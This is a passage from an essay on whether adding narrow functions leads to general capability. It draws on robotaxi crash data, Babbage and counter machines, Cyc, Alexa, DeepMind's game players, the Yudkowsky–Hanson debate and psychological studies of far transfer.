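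But Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and a person in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's method would include such a crash. Another case, from Dallas in September, is disputable. A robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

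Tesla hasn't driven far enough to show how often its cars have the worst crashes. At the human rate in the table, a fleet would have about an even chance of driving 3.1 million miles without a serious injury. A clean record over that distance is therefore almost no evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect, and no evidence that they match Waymo's.

The two fleets also drive in different places. Waymo serves busy city centres. The service areas Tesla added in mid-2026 were in quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre, according to Reuters reporting cited by Live in the Future. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) gives a median speed of 1 mile per hour just before impact in 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports. Crashes at such low speeds are unlikely to hurt anyone, but the cars may not have faced much difficult driving.

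Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars themselves, while other companies' remote staff usually advise the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of Tesla's crashes happened while remote staff were driving. Tesla includes such crashes in its count. But a crash rate doesn't show how often remote staff prevented a crash, so neither company's figures measure the software alone.

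Tesla began by selling lane-keeping and now runs cars with nobody in the driving seat. Whatever its true crash rate, this is further than Urmson's analogy allows, because practising jumping never leads to even a short flight in easy conditions. It is still unclear whether Tesla got there by the route Urmson was criticising.

### Features, modules and one network

Lane-keeping is a feature, because a driver can use it without the others. A program that spots cyclists in a camera image is a module, because it is useful only to a larger system that uses its output. In the car argument, accumulation means adding features. Building a driver out of modules is more like building an engine out of parts, because no one expects a single part to move the car by itself.

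In early versions of FSD, neural networks identified lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, and a large body of hand-written code decided what the car should do. Engineers wrote rules for junctions, parked lorries and whatever else the cars got wrong. This resembled the patching of early chatbots and had the same weakness, because new situations arise on the road faster than programmers can write rules for them.

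In early 2024, Tesla replaced most of this with version 12. Its release notes describe a single "end-to-end" network for city streets, which learned from millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. In end-to-end training, the network receives camera images, produces a driving action or path, and learns to match what a good human driver did in the same situation. If the cars handle roundabouts badly, engineers find more clips of people driving round them well rather than writing a rule for roundabouts.

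Tesla removed its safety monitors about two years after this change, having not done so in the previous eight years of adding features. That fits the view that adding features had gone as far as it could and that a different method was needed. But the timing is weak evidence, because during the same two years Tesla also fitted faster computers, collected far more data, chose small areas to start in and hired remote operators. It has also kept enlarging the network. Teslarati reports that version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters (essentially weights) as earlier builds.

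Waymo didn't need a single network to offer driverless rides. When it opened them to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, it used separate modules for seeing, predicting and planning, several of which were neural networks. It has since moved towards large shared models too. In a technical account from December 2025, Waymo described one "foundation model" that supports its driving, its simulator and the program that grades its driving. The company trains the whole system together but keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads inside it, partly so that a separate safety check can inspect them.

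The two companies started from opposite plans, and both have ended up replacing hand-written rules with training. Neither reached Level 4 by adding one more feature, but Tesla's features led customers to buy millions of cars with cameras, and those cars recorded the driving from which the new network learned. This is closer to indirect construction than to accumulation, since the company used a narrow product to collect training data for a different one. A firm that had followed Urmson's advice and skipped driver assistance would have had to collect its data some other way, as Waymo did with its test fleet.

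There is also evidence that driving ability transfers between cities. Waymo's cars have an injury rate of 0.93 per million miles in the Atlanta area, the newest of the five places in its analysis, and 0.57 in Phoenix, where they have driven 15 times as far. Both rates are less than a third of the rate for human drivers. Waymo maps and tests each city before opening there, so the cars had some preparation for Atlanta. The results still suggest that most of what the system needs in a new city carries over from earlier ones.

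### From cars to robots

Tesla, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the British company Wayve all say that driving software will carry over to other machines. If they are right, the car argument is weaker still, because work on a narrow technology would be useful outside its field. When Musk announced a humanoid robot in 2021, later named Optimus, he said that a Tesla was already a robot on wheels, so it made sense to put the same technology into a human shape.

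The idea is partly right, because a car and a walking robot both have to work out from camera images where solid objects are, how far away they are and where people are going. They can also use the same chips, and the same data centres can train their networks. But engineers train a car's network never to touch anything, whereas most of the useful work in a house or factory consists of touching things with the right amount of force. Driving video doesn't record touch, so a robot can't learn from it what a slipping plate feels like.

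Tesla gave its most specific account at an event in September 2022, where it showed Optimus using the same type of network that its cars use to map the space around them. An engineer explained that the main change was the training data, which the team had to collect again for the robot. In Chollet's terms, Tesla reused a learning system rather than a skill. The design carried over, but the demonstration does not show that learning to drive helped, because the robot's version had to learn from the robot's own surroundings.

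In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, presented a simulator that generates realistic video of what a car would see after each possible action. He also showed it generating scenes for the Optimus robot. The method works for both machines, but video of a simulated robot can't show how well a real one performs or how much the driving data contributed.

Public appearances by robots can mislead in a simpler way, because viewers may not know that people are controlling the robots. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled much of what Optimus robots did as they served drinks and chatted with guests.

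XPeng's claims go further. In November 2025, it announced that one model, which turns images and instructions into actions, would serve its cars, robotaxis, flying vehicles and a humanoid robot called Iron. Iron walked so naturally on stage that some viewers suspected a person was inside, and the company later cut open the covering of its leg to show the machinery. The walk was real, but it demonstrated Iron's motors, joints and balance rather than the shared model, which XPeng had only announced. The company also said it planned to start mass production by the end of 2026.

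Wayve has the best evidence of the three, all of it about driving. The company has trained end-to-end networks since its early years and has put its software into different types of vehicle, including vans. In 2025, it reported that a system trained mainly in Britain had adapted to American roads after about 500 hours of local driving data. Driving on the other side of the road, with different signs and junctions, is a real change, and 500 hours is very little compared with the original training, but this is still near transfer. Wayve is extrapolating from it when it hopes that the same intelligence will eventually run many kinds of robots.

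A fairly simple experiment could test the larger claim. Engineers would give two identical robots the same amount of practice at a task such as clearing a table. One robot's network would start from weights trained on driving, and the other's from weights trained on an equal amount of ordinary video. If the first robot learned faster or ended up better, the driving would have helped. Without the second robot, engineers couldn't tell whether a good performance came from the driving or from the practice, the hardware or general experience with video. Researchers who pool data from many kinds of robot make similar comparisons, but a company that wants to sell a robot has little need to, since customers only care whether it can clear the table.

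So far, adding driver-assistance features has made vehicles more capable only at driving. Driving is a broad task for a machine. A robotaxi has to deal with ducks, floods, police officers' hand signals and passengers who leave the door open, and Chollet counts a car that could drive anywhere as an example of broad generalisation. Waymo and Tesla have both come some way towards that, which is evidence that software can handle situations its makers did not list. But even a car that drove perfectly in every city would be unable to cook dinner or draft a will, so a sceptic could fairly argue that its capability was still limited to driving.

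## Machines and programs that gained functions: computers, Cyc, Alexa and game players

Cars have gained functions for decades but are still machines for driving. Calculating machines also started with a narrow job, but they led to the computer, which can run any program written for it.

### Babbage's two engines

In the 1820s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage set out to build a machine that would produce numerical tables for navigators, astronomers and engineers. Clerks calculated these tables by hand and made many mistakes. Babbage's Difference Engine used a shortcut called the method of differences, so it only had to add. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7 between them, and the gaps always grow by 2. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. More complicated formulas need more rounds of addition, so the design had a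 column of wheels for each round.

Babbage could have kept adding columns to his Difference Engine. Each one would have let the machine handle more formulas, but it would still have produced only tables, because its gears fixed the order of the additions.

In the mid-1830s, Babbage designed a different machine, the Analytical Engine. It had a store for numbers and a separate unit for arithmetic, and it took its instructions from punched cards like those that controlled silk looms. It could repeat some of the cards or skip ahead, depending on a result it had just reached. Babbage arrived at this design while working out how to feed the Difference Engine's results back into its earlier columns. His work on a narrow machine led to a general one, but through a new design rather than extra columns.

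Babbage completed neither the Difference Engine nor the Analytical Engine. In 1991, the Science Museum in London built a working Difference Engine from his later drawings. Machines with abilities like those of the Analytical Engine didn't appear until the 1940s. The US Army paid for one of them, ENIAC, to calculate artillery tables, but its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

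### A machine with two instructions

A much simpler machine shows why the ability to repeat or skip instructions matters so much. A counter machine has a few counters, each of which holds a whole number from zero upwards. It follows a numbered list of instructions, of which there are only two kinds:

- Add one to a counter, then go to the next line.
- If a counter is zero, jump to a given line. Otherwise, subtract one from it and go to the next line.

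Suppose counters A and B hold the two numbers to add, and a third counter, Z, holds zero. This program adds B to A:

1. If B is zero, jump to line 4. Otherwise, subtract one from B.
2. Add one to A.
3. If Z is zero, jump to line 1. Otherwise, subtract one from Z.

Z is always zero, so line 3 sends the machine back to line 1. If A starts at 2 and B at 3, the first pass through the program changes them to 3 and 2, the second to 4 and 1, and the third to 5 and 0. B is now zero, so the machine jumps to line 4, which doesn't exist, and stops with the answer 5 in A.

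The same three lines can add any two numbers, however large. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a programmer can build it from loops like this one, then use it to build division and powers.

Without the jump, the machine would go through its list once and stop. A program of 100 lines could add 100 to a number, but no program could add whatever number was in B. New instructions such as "add seven" or "add seventy" would make some programs shorter without removing that limit. The conditional jump removes it, because how many steps the machine runs then depends on the numbers in the counters rather than on the length of the program.

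In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proved that, with suitable coding, a machine with only two counters can compute anything that any computer can, provided the counters can hold numbers of any size. The code packs a list of numbers into one. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5², which is 600. Doubling the code to 1,200, or 2⁴ × 3¹ × 5², adds one to the first number on the list. If the code is odd, the first number is zero. A program can double the code with one spare counter, by adding two to the spare each time it subtracts one from the original.

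In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine when given a description of it. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. Turing also proved that no step-by-step procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so there are questions that no such machine can answer.

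How much an added function matters therefore depends on what the machine can already do. Once a machine has the conditional jump, further instructions no longer extend what it can compute. A built-in multiplication instruction makes programs shorter and much faster, but a programmer could always have written a program that does the same thing without it.

### The jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch calls this kind of change a "jump to universality". According to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he considers it a seminal moment in human culture. He credits Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel with discovering, in the 1930s, that machines could perform any conceivable computation. Babbage and the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, had hinted at this a century earlier.

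Deutsch finds the same pattern in older inventions. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. An alphabet can spell words that its inventors never heard. He argues that the people who made these changes were usually trying to solve an immediate problem, and that universality was a side effect. If so, narrow work can produce a general system without anyone planning it.

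Each of these systems is universal only within its own domain. For example, a writer can spell every word in a novel with an alphabet, but the alphabet doesn't help anyone think of a plot.

### The calculator chip

A later calculator also moved from fixed wiring to programs. In April 1969, the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a small maker of memory chips, for a set of twelve chips to run a desktop calculator. According to Intel, its engineer Ted Hoff thought the design was too cumbersome and looked for an alternative. Intel made four chips instead, including a small programmable processor called the 4004. Google Arts & Culture describes the result as a computer programmed to act like a calculator.

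Busicom received its first fully working 4004 in March 1971. It later ran into financial trouble and sold Intel its sales rights to the chip, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019). Intel then sold the chip for many other uses. Manufacturers, who had needed a different chip design for each product, could now use the same chip and change the software.

Hoff's design was general partly because leaving most of the calculator's functions to software was simpler than wiring each one into hardware. The order from Busicom may not have been essential to the microprocessor's invention. IEEE Computer Society's *Happy 50th Birthday 4004 and Thank You* notes that Texas Instruments developed its own microprocessor at around the same time, and that nobody may ever know whether it or Intel had one working first.

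Busicom's finished product was still a calculator. Its owners could do sums and print the results, but they couldn't install a game, even though the chip inside could have run one.

### Universal but not competent

A universal machine can run any program, but someone has to supply the program. With enough extra storage, the 4004 could in principle run a modern language model. A small model with seven billion weights does about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. The 4004 carried out about 60,000 instructions a second, so even at one operation per instruction it would take nearly three days to produce one word. In practice it would probably take years, because the chip handled only four binary digits at a time.

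In 1971, the lack of a language model to run was a bigger obstacle than speed. Engineers with a modern computer still wouldn't have known how to train a language model, and they would have had far too little digital text to train it on. A universal machine's competence depends on its programs and data, which its universality doesn't supply.

Chess programs and language models both run on universal computers, so computational universality can't be what separates narrow AI from general AI. This limits what the history of the computer can show about AI, but that history does show that one added function can make a whole class of tasks possible. If something similar is to happen in AI, it will have to be at a different threshold, such as the point at which a program can learn whatever else it needs. Douglas Lenat spent almost 40 years trying to get Cyc to that point by having people enter knowledge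 by hand.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. Expert systems were failing for lack of common sense, and Lenat planned to write it down. Cyc's staff entered statements in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but their heart isn't, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

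Lenat thought the project faced a chicken-and-egg problem, because a program needs knowledge in order to read, but has no easy way to acquire knowledge without reading. For example, "pen" probably means a writing tool in "the pen is in the box" and an animal enclosure in "the box is in the pen", but only someone who knows the sizes of these things can tell. Lenat planned to enter about a million statements by hand, and hoped they would form a "critical mass" that would let Cyc start learning the rest from text in the mid-1990s.

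By 1995, Cyc had about a million handwritten statements, which had taken a century of working time. Lenat wrote that the system was moving towards the point where it could support learning, and that he had very high hopes for the next decade. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the total at tens of millions of statements, after about 50 people had worked on the project for four decades, or around 2,000 person-years. Software had sped up the process, but people still checked every new statement by hand. Cyc had at least ten times as much knowledge as Lenat had once thought it would need, but it still couldn't learn by itself as he had hoped.

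Cyc could draw conclusions that no one had entered. Lenat and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describe a person watching their daughter take her first step. Cyc infers that the person is probably smiling by combining several general rules, including that people love their children, that a loved one's success makes people happy, and that happy people smile. It can list these rules as its reasons. The rule about loving one's children would also help with questions about funerals or school plays. Unlike a new part in a car, a new fact in Cyc can combine with old ones.

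The same example helps explain why the facts didn't produce general intelligence. Most common-sense rules have exceptions. If each rule in a chain holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of six is right about 74% of the time and a chain of 20 only about 36%. Cyc tried to handle exceptions by comparing arguments for and against a conclusion and by recording the contexts in which a rule applied. But all this takes time, and adding rules creates more combinations to search. Lenat and Marcus admit that nobody has found a way for programs to reason fast enough in such an expressive language.

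Some knowledge is also very hard to write down. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even ordinary English can fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Even if staff entered "cats have whiskers" and thousands of similar statements into a program, it still couldn't pick out a cat in a photograph.

In a debate that began in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed testing how much knowledge such a program contains by replacing all its English words with random labels and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, because the rules of chess contain everything it needs. He thought Cyc would be left with a little mathematics. The test is somewhat unfair, because Cyc could still make the same deductions with the new labels. But no one could tell that a deduction was about a smile, because only the English word connected Cyc's concept to actual faces.

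His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, thought Cyc was promising. He praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of its knowledge and expected serious AI projects to import it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, says Yudkowsky was obviously right about Cyc. The most advanced AI systems do not use Cyc's knowledge, and language models learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text.

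*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research because the system was closed to outsiders. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Lenat's own staff, who had full access, never made Cyc capable of taking over their work.

Cyc did find customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request in ordinary language and get a list of patients, with the reasoning behind each choice. But even after more than 30 years of adding common sense to Cyc, Lucid first had to do a good deal of specialised work, adding new medical information and building a new interface.

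### Alexa's skills

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is closer to the car. Amazon launched it in November 2014 and in 2015 began letting outside developers add "skills", small programs for jobs such as ordering a pizza, reading out a recipe or running a quiz. Amazon counted about 10,000 skills by early 2017 and more than 100,000 by 2019.

To make a skill, a developer typically wrote sample phrases users might say, with blanks for details such as a pizza's size, and wrote code to handle each request. Alexa turned the user's speech into text, matched it to a phrase and passed the details to the skill. People often had to know a skill's name to open it, and many used Alexa mainly for music, timers and the weather.

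When Amazon improved speech recognition, every Alexa skill benefited, but the skills didn't improve each other. A recipe skill might find a dish that took 40 minutes, and a restaurant skill might book a table, but neither could work out that the booking left too little time to cook. A developer could write a skill that combined two others, but 100,000 skills make about five billion pairs, and many everyday requests involve more than two skills.

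In February 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around language models. The models interpret a request, select the services it requires and pass information from one service to another. Amazon kept its connections to music services, lights and shops because a language model can plan an evening but can't book a table without a connection to a booking service.

Alexa's skills became more useful once Amazon added a language model that could choose among them and combine them. The conditional jump had a similar effect on computers, although Alexa+ is far from universal in its competence. Developers had not produced this ability by writing more skills.

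### Game players that lost their parts

Game-playing programs developed very differently. From 1997 to 2019, each of the best-known systems relied less on game-specific knowledge than its predecessor, and the later ones could play more games.

| Program | What it played | What its makers supplied for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess | The rules, special chips, opening moves and a detailed method of scoring positions |
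| AlphaGo, 2015 | Go | The rules, records of human games and hand-designed features |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Go | The rules and the symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | The rules |
| MuZero, 2019 | The same three games and 57 Atari video games | The legal moves in the current position, and rewards or results |
| Gato, 2022 | Atari games, plus tasks with text, images and robots | Recorded examples of good play |

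Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second and scored them using thousands of features that its engineers had chosen and tuned. Nearly everything that made it strong was specific to chess, and it couldn't play Go.

DeepMind built AlphaGo around two neural networks. One suggested promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the program could concentrate its search on a small part of the possibilities. The first network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A University of Alberta timeline records that AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

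AlphaGo Zero combined the two networks into one and learned without human games. It started with random moves and trained on its own games, using its search to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Within three days, it played better than the version that beat Lee.

AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi using the same learning method, with almost the same settings. DeepMind dropped a shortcut that relied on a Go board looking the same when rotated, because this isn't true of chess. But it trained a separate network for each game from scratch, so nothing learned in chess carried over to Go, and no single trained network could play all three games.

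MuZero could plan without using the rules of the game. It learned to predict which moves looked promising, what reward would follow and who was likely to win, then used these predictions to plan. This allowed DeepMind to apply it to video games, where it had no set of rules to search with. Again, each game had its own network.

Up to this point, DeepMind had broadened the line mostly by removing parts that were tied to one game. This made the learning method more general. In Chollet's terms, the method was a better road builder, and the programs trained with it were separate roads.

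AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of practice to replace the knowledge in human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, or about 19 a second. This was possible because a computer can play Go quickly and tell exactly who has won. Many useful tasks, such as founding a company, cannot be practised that quickly or judged that exactly.

DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato used the same weights for every task. DeepMind converted all the data into sequences of numbers so that the network could predict the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. Gato achieved at least half an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

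Gato therefore gained breadth as tasks were added, which the car argument allows. But it mostly copied examples from specialised programs that had already learned the tasks by themselves, and it often performed worse than they did. The relevant test for signs of general capability is whether training on the 604 tasks helped Gato with other tasks.

DeepMind tried this with four tasks left out of the training. It gave the trained network a limited number of examples of each and compared it with a network that started from scratch. The earlier training helped with some tasks, such as a simulated robot assembling objects, but in an Atari boxing game the network that started from scratch did better. Four tasks are too few to show whether positive or negative transfer is more common.

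### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about "foom", Yudkowsky's term for a sudden rise in which one AI system becomes far more capable than everything else. They disagreed partly about where broad ability comes from. Yudkowsky put more weight on a good underlying design, which he called architecture, while Hanson emphasised a large stock of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies.

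Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side. DeepMind got a stronger player by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had developed over centuries. The new program was also simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, with one network instead of two and no hand-designed features, so it didn't seem to need components from a large market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human.

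He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is unusually well suited to learning through self-play. But he argued that if progress depends on slowly collecting knowledge and parts for each domain, progress in Go should have depended on that too.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted simple tools could do very well at particular tasks. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and statisticians use one simple method to make predictions in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable addition to the collection of such tools, but said the collection was still nowhere near human-level AI. In most software, he said, the hard part is combining simple tools in very complicated ways. He thought the best evidence about what a broad system needs would come from broad systems, such as the human brain, rather than from a program that plays one game.

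Hanson's reply is convincing on breadth. AlphaGo Zero mastered one game without human knowledge, but a program might still need such knowledge for thousands of different tasks, many of which depend on human habits and institutions that self-play would not reveal. Yudkowsky is more convincing on specialised parts, because in this case a simpler design beat a more complicated one and was soon able to learn other games.

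Language models have since provided some evidence for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design outperformed many specialised programs. But as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, developers train such models on a large part of everything people have written, which suggests that accumulated human knowledge matters a great deal. The review also found that Yudkowsky never clearly predicted in the original debate that simple designs would generalise widely, although he later claimed to have argued something close to that.

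Cyc and language models both depend on a great deal of human knowledge. Lenat's staff entered Cyc's knowledge one statement at a time, in a form that people had designed. Developers train language models on ordinary text, and the training determines how the network stores the knowledge. This suggests that Hanson was right about the importance of knowledge but wrong about how AI systems would get it.

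### The limits of a few famous cases

The famous cases are a biased sample. People write histories of the 4004 because it helped change the world, but hardly anyone writes about a sewing machine that gained 50 stitches and could still only sew. If only one narrow machine in 10,000 ever led to a general one, histories of technology might still be full of examples. Without a list of all the machines that gained functions, including the forgotten ones, nobody can calculate how often added functions lead to general capability.

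Hindsight also makes the important step look obvious. The conditional jump now looks like the threshold in the history of computing, while Lenat's threshold of a million statements seems never to have existed. This was hard to know in 1984. Lenat thought his project had little chance of success but saw no alternative to trying. Anyone who tries to identify the ingredient missing from AI today is in much the same position.

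The causes are also hard to separate. Between Deep Blue and Gato, computers became much faster, researchers found better ways to train networks, and DeepMind had the money to use both. Removing game-specific parts may have made the programs broader, or these other changes may have made those parts unnecessary. Similarly, Cyc's failure to reach Lenat's goal could reflect the limits of handwritten knowledge in general, or only the limits of storing it as logic.

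DeepMind ran a controlled comparison that gives evidence about the value of human games. It trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games instead of self-play. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Nobody built a second Cyc with the same staff and budget but a different way of storing knowledge, so the effect of Cyc's storage method can't be separated out in the same way.

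## How far practice carries over in people

In the nineteenth century, many teachers defended Latin by arguing that it trained the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, a 1901 paper by the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, reported experiments that cast doubt on this idea.

### Rectangles and shared elements

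In one experiment, people guessed the areas of various shapes without being told how close they were. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they took the first test again. They had become much better at judging the rectangles, but most had improved less on other shapes, and some hadn't improved on them at all.

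Judging even neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that difference could have been luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth found more jumps in error between neighbouring sizes than chance could easily explain in four of the six sets of guesses they checked. They concluded that people had learned many particular sizes rather than a general skill of judging area.

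In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on marking other kinds of word. From all their experiments, they concluded that improvement at one task rarely brings equal improvement at another, however similar.

They attributed the gains that did carry over to what the two tasks had in common. For example, one person realised that he tended to guess too low and could correct for this whatever the shape. On this theory, near transfer should be common because similar tasks share many elements, and far transfer should be rare.

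Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that they had tested only whether practice made people better at other tasks. It might instead have helped them learn those tasks faster, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. Most later experiments did not test learning speed either.

### Eighty digits

In a digit-span test, someone reads out digits at a steady pace and the listener repeats them in order. Most people manage about seven. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that one student reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Anders Ericsson remembers him as about as typical an undergraduate as he could have hoped to find.

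After three months of practice, the researchers read Faloon letters instead of digits. He could repeat about six consonants, which is ordinary.

Faloon was a keen runner, and he remembered digits by turning groups of them into running times. For example, he would remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. Chase and Ericsson concluded that skilled people like him store such groups in long-term memory and learn to retrieve them very quickly. The method let Faloon remember more digits without enlarging his short-term memory, but it didn't work for consonants because he couldn't turn them into running times.

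This fits the theory of shared elements, as does a case in which practice did carry over. Chase and Ericsson note that experts in mental arithmetic usually have a digit span two or three times the normal one. This is a side effect of holding many digits in mind while they calculate.

### Brain training, chess and music

Faloon was one person practising one unusual skill. Since then, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on activities that might improve mental ability more broadly. Many concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In a typical exercise, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item shown two places earlier. If working memory limits reasoning in general, strengthening it might help with almost any task that requires reasoning.

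*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) presents three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments on children. On tests of other abilities and school subjects, children who had learned chess gained 0.34 standard deviations more than children who hadn't. One standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

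These look like modest but useful gains. They mostly disappear when the children in the comparison group also have something to do.

| Training, and what the researchers tested | Gain over children given no special activity | Gain over children given another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music; other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory; other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
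| Working memory; other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Children in a training programme get a new activity and attention from adults as well as the training, and they may try harder on the final test because they expect to improve. A comparison group that carries on as normal gets none of this, so the difference between the groups includes the effects of novelty and expectation. If the comparison group does something equally engaging, those effects largely cancel out. The gain on other memory tasks hardly changes with this kind of comparison group, which suggests that near transfer is real.

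The comparison group's activity also affects the results. In *Cognitive Training* (2022), Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that repeatedly reported medium to large gains from one memory programme for older adults. Its comparison groups often only filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual-search task, they found a small gain on similar tasks and none on different ones.

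An active comparison group can hide a benefit that both activities share. If any demanding activity improves the mind a little, both groups will improve, and comparing them will show only whether chess or memory training helps more than visual search.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people, including adults, and added video games and exercise games. The average far transfer was 0.12 before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when the analysis used only active comparison groups and adjusted for publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures.

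### The objection to averages

In 2019, Green and 47 other researchers in the field objected to treating "brain training" as one thing. They argued that programmes differ and should have different effects, and that experimenters' methods vary too much for easy comparison. Some programmes could therefore work even if the average effect is near zero.

Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can check this. If some programmes worked and others did nothing, the average would be above zero, and results would vary more than chance would produce. They found almost no such variation. If some programmes worked, the average could be exactly zero only if others made people worse, which they consider absurd.

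The reply is convincing about large benefits, at least for working-memory training, which researchers have tested most. It is weaker for chess, because only three chess studies had an active comparison group. Other reviewers' results are also less uniform. *Training Willpower* (2022) lists 16 meta-analyses of training in mental control, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer.

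The figure of 0.00 is also more exact than the evidence allows. When Sala and colleagues found no sign of an effect after testing for publication bias, they generally chose the estimate closest to zero. Without that correction, working-memory training had an average far-transfer effect of 0.03 in studies with active comparison groups, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.07. The top of that range is about one IQ point.

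These experiments show that far transfer from a short course is small, but not that it is zero. One IQ point is a poor return for someone buying a brain-training course. But an improvement of only a hundredth of the direct gain can still matter if it reaches enough other tasks, and these experiments couldn't detect one that small.

### What school does

Schooling, unlike brain training, appears to raise scores on intelligence tests. People who spend longer in education score higher, but this is partly because people with higher scores tend to stay in education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection by pooling studies of 615,812 people that used three methods.

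The first method compares people who had similar childhood test scores but spent different lengths of time in education. Each extra year was associated with about 1.2 more IQ points. However, a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Among children with the same score, the more able ones may stay in education longer and do better later, even if the extra schooling has no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that this could account for the small apparent gain from higher education.

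The second method uses changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different districts. Researchers could therefore compare the military service test scores of young men from districts that had made the change and districts that hadn't. That study found a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling, and the average across all studies of this kind was about 2.1. These reforms mainly affected pupils who would otherwise have left early, so the result may not apply to everyone.

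Researchers using the third method compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. This method gives the largest estimate, 5.2 points, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

The three methods have different weaknesses and all point to a gain, so schooling probably raises test scores. But schooling isn't a good test of far transfer, because a school year takes hundreds of hours and covers reading, arithmetic, science and much else, some of which appears on the tests. In the studies of starting dates, schooling added 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly and 3.8 on other tests. The second gain is more relevant to far transfer, but it could still come from familiarity with tests or from many separate skills.

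*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) looked for a change in general ability itself. The study followed 1,091 older people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at the age of 11. At about 70, the participants took ten tests, including recalling stories, completing patterns and repeating digits backwards. People who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so the researchers could summarise much of the variation in scores with a single general factor.

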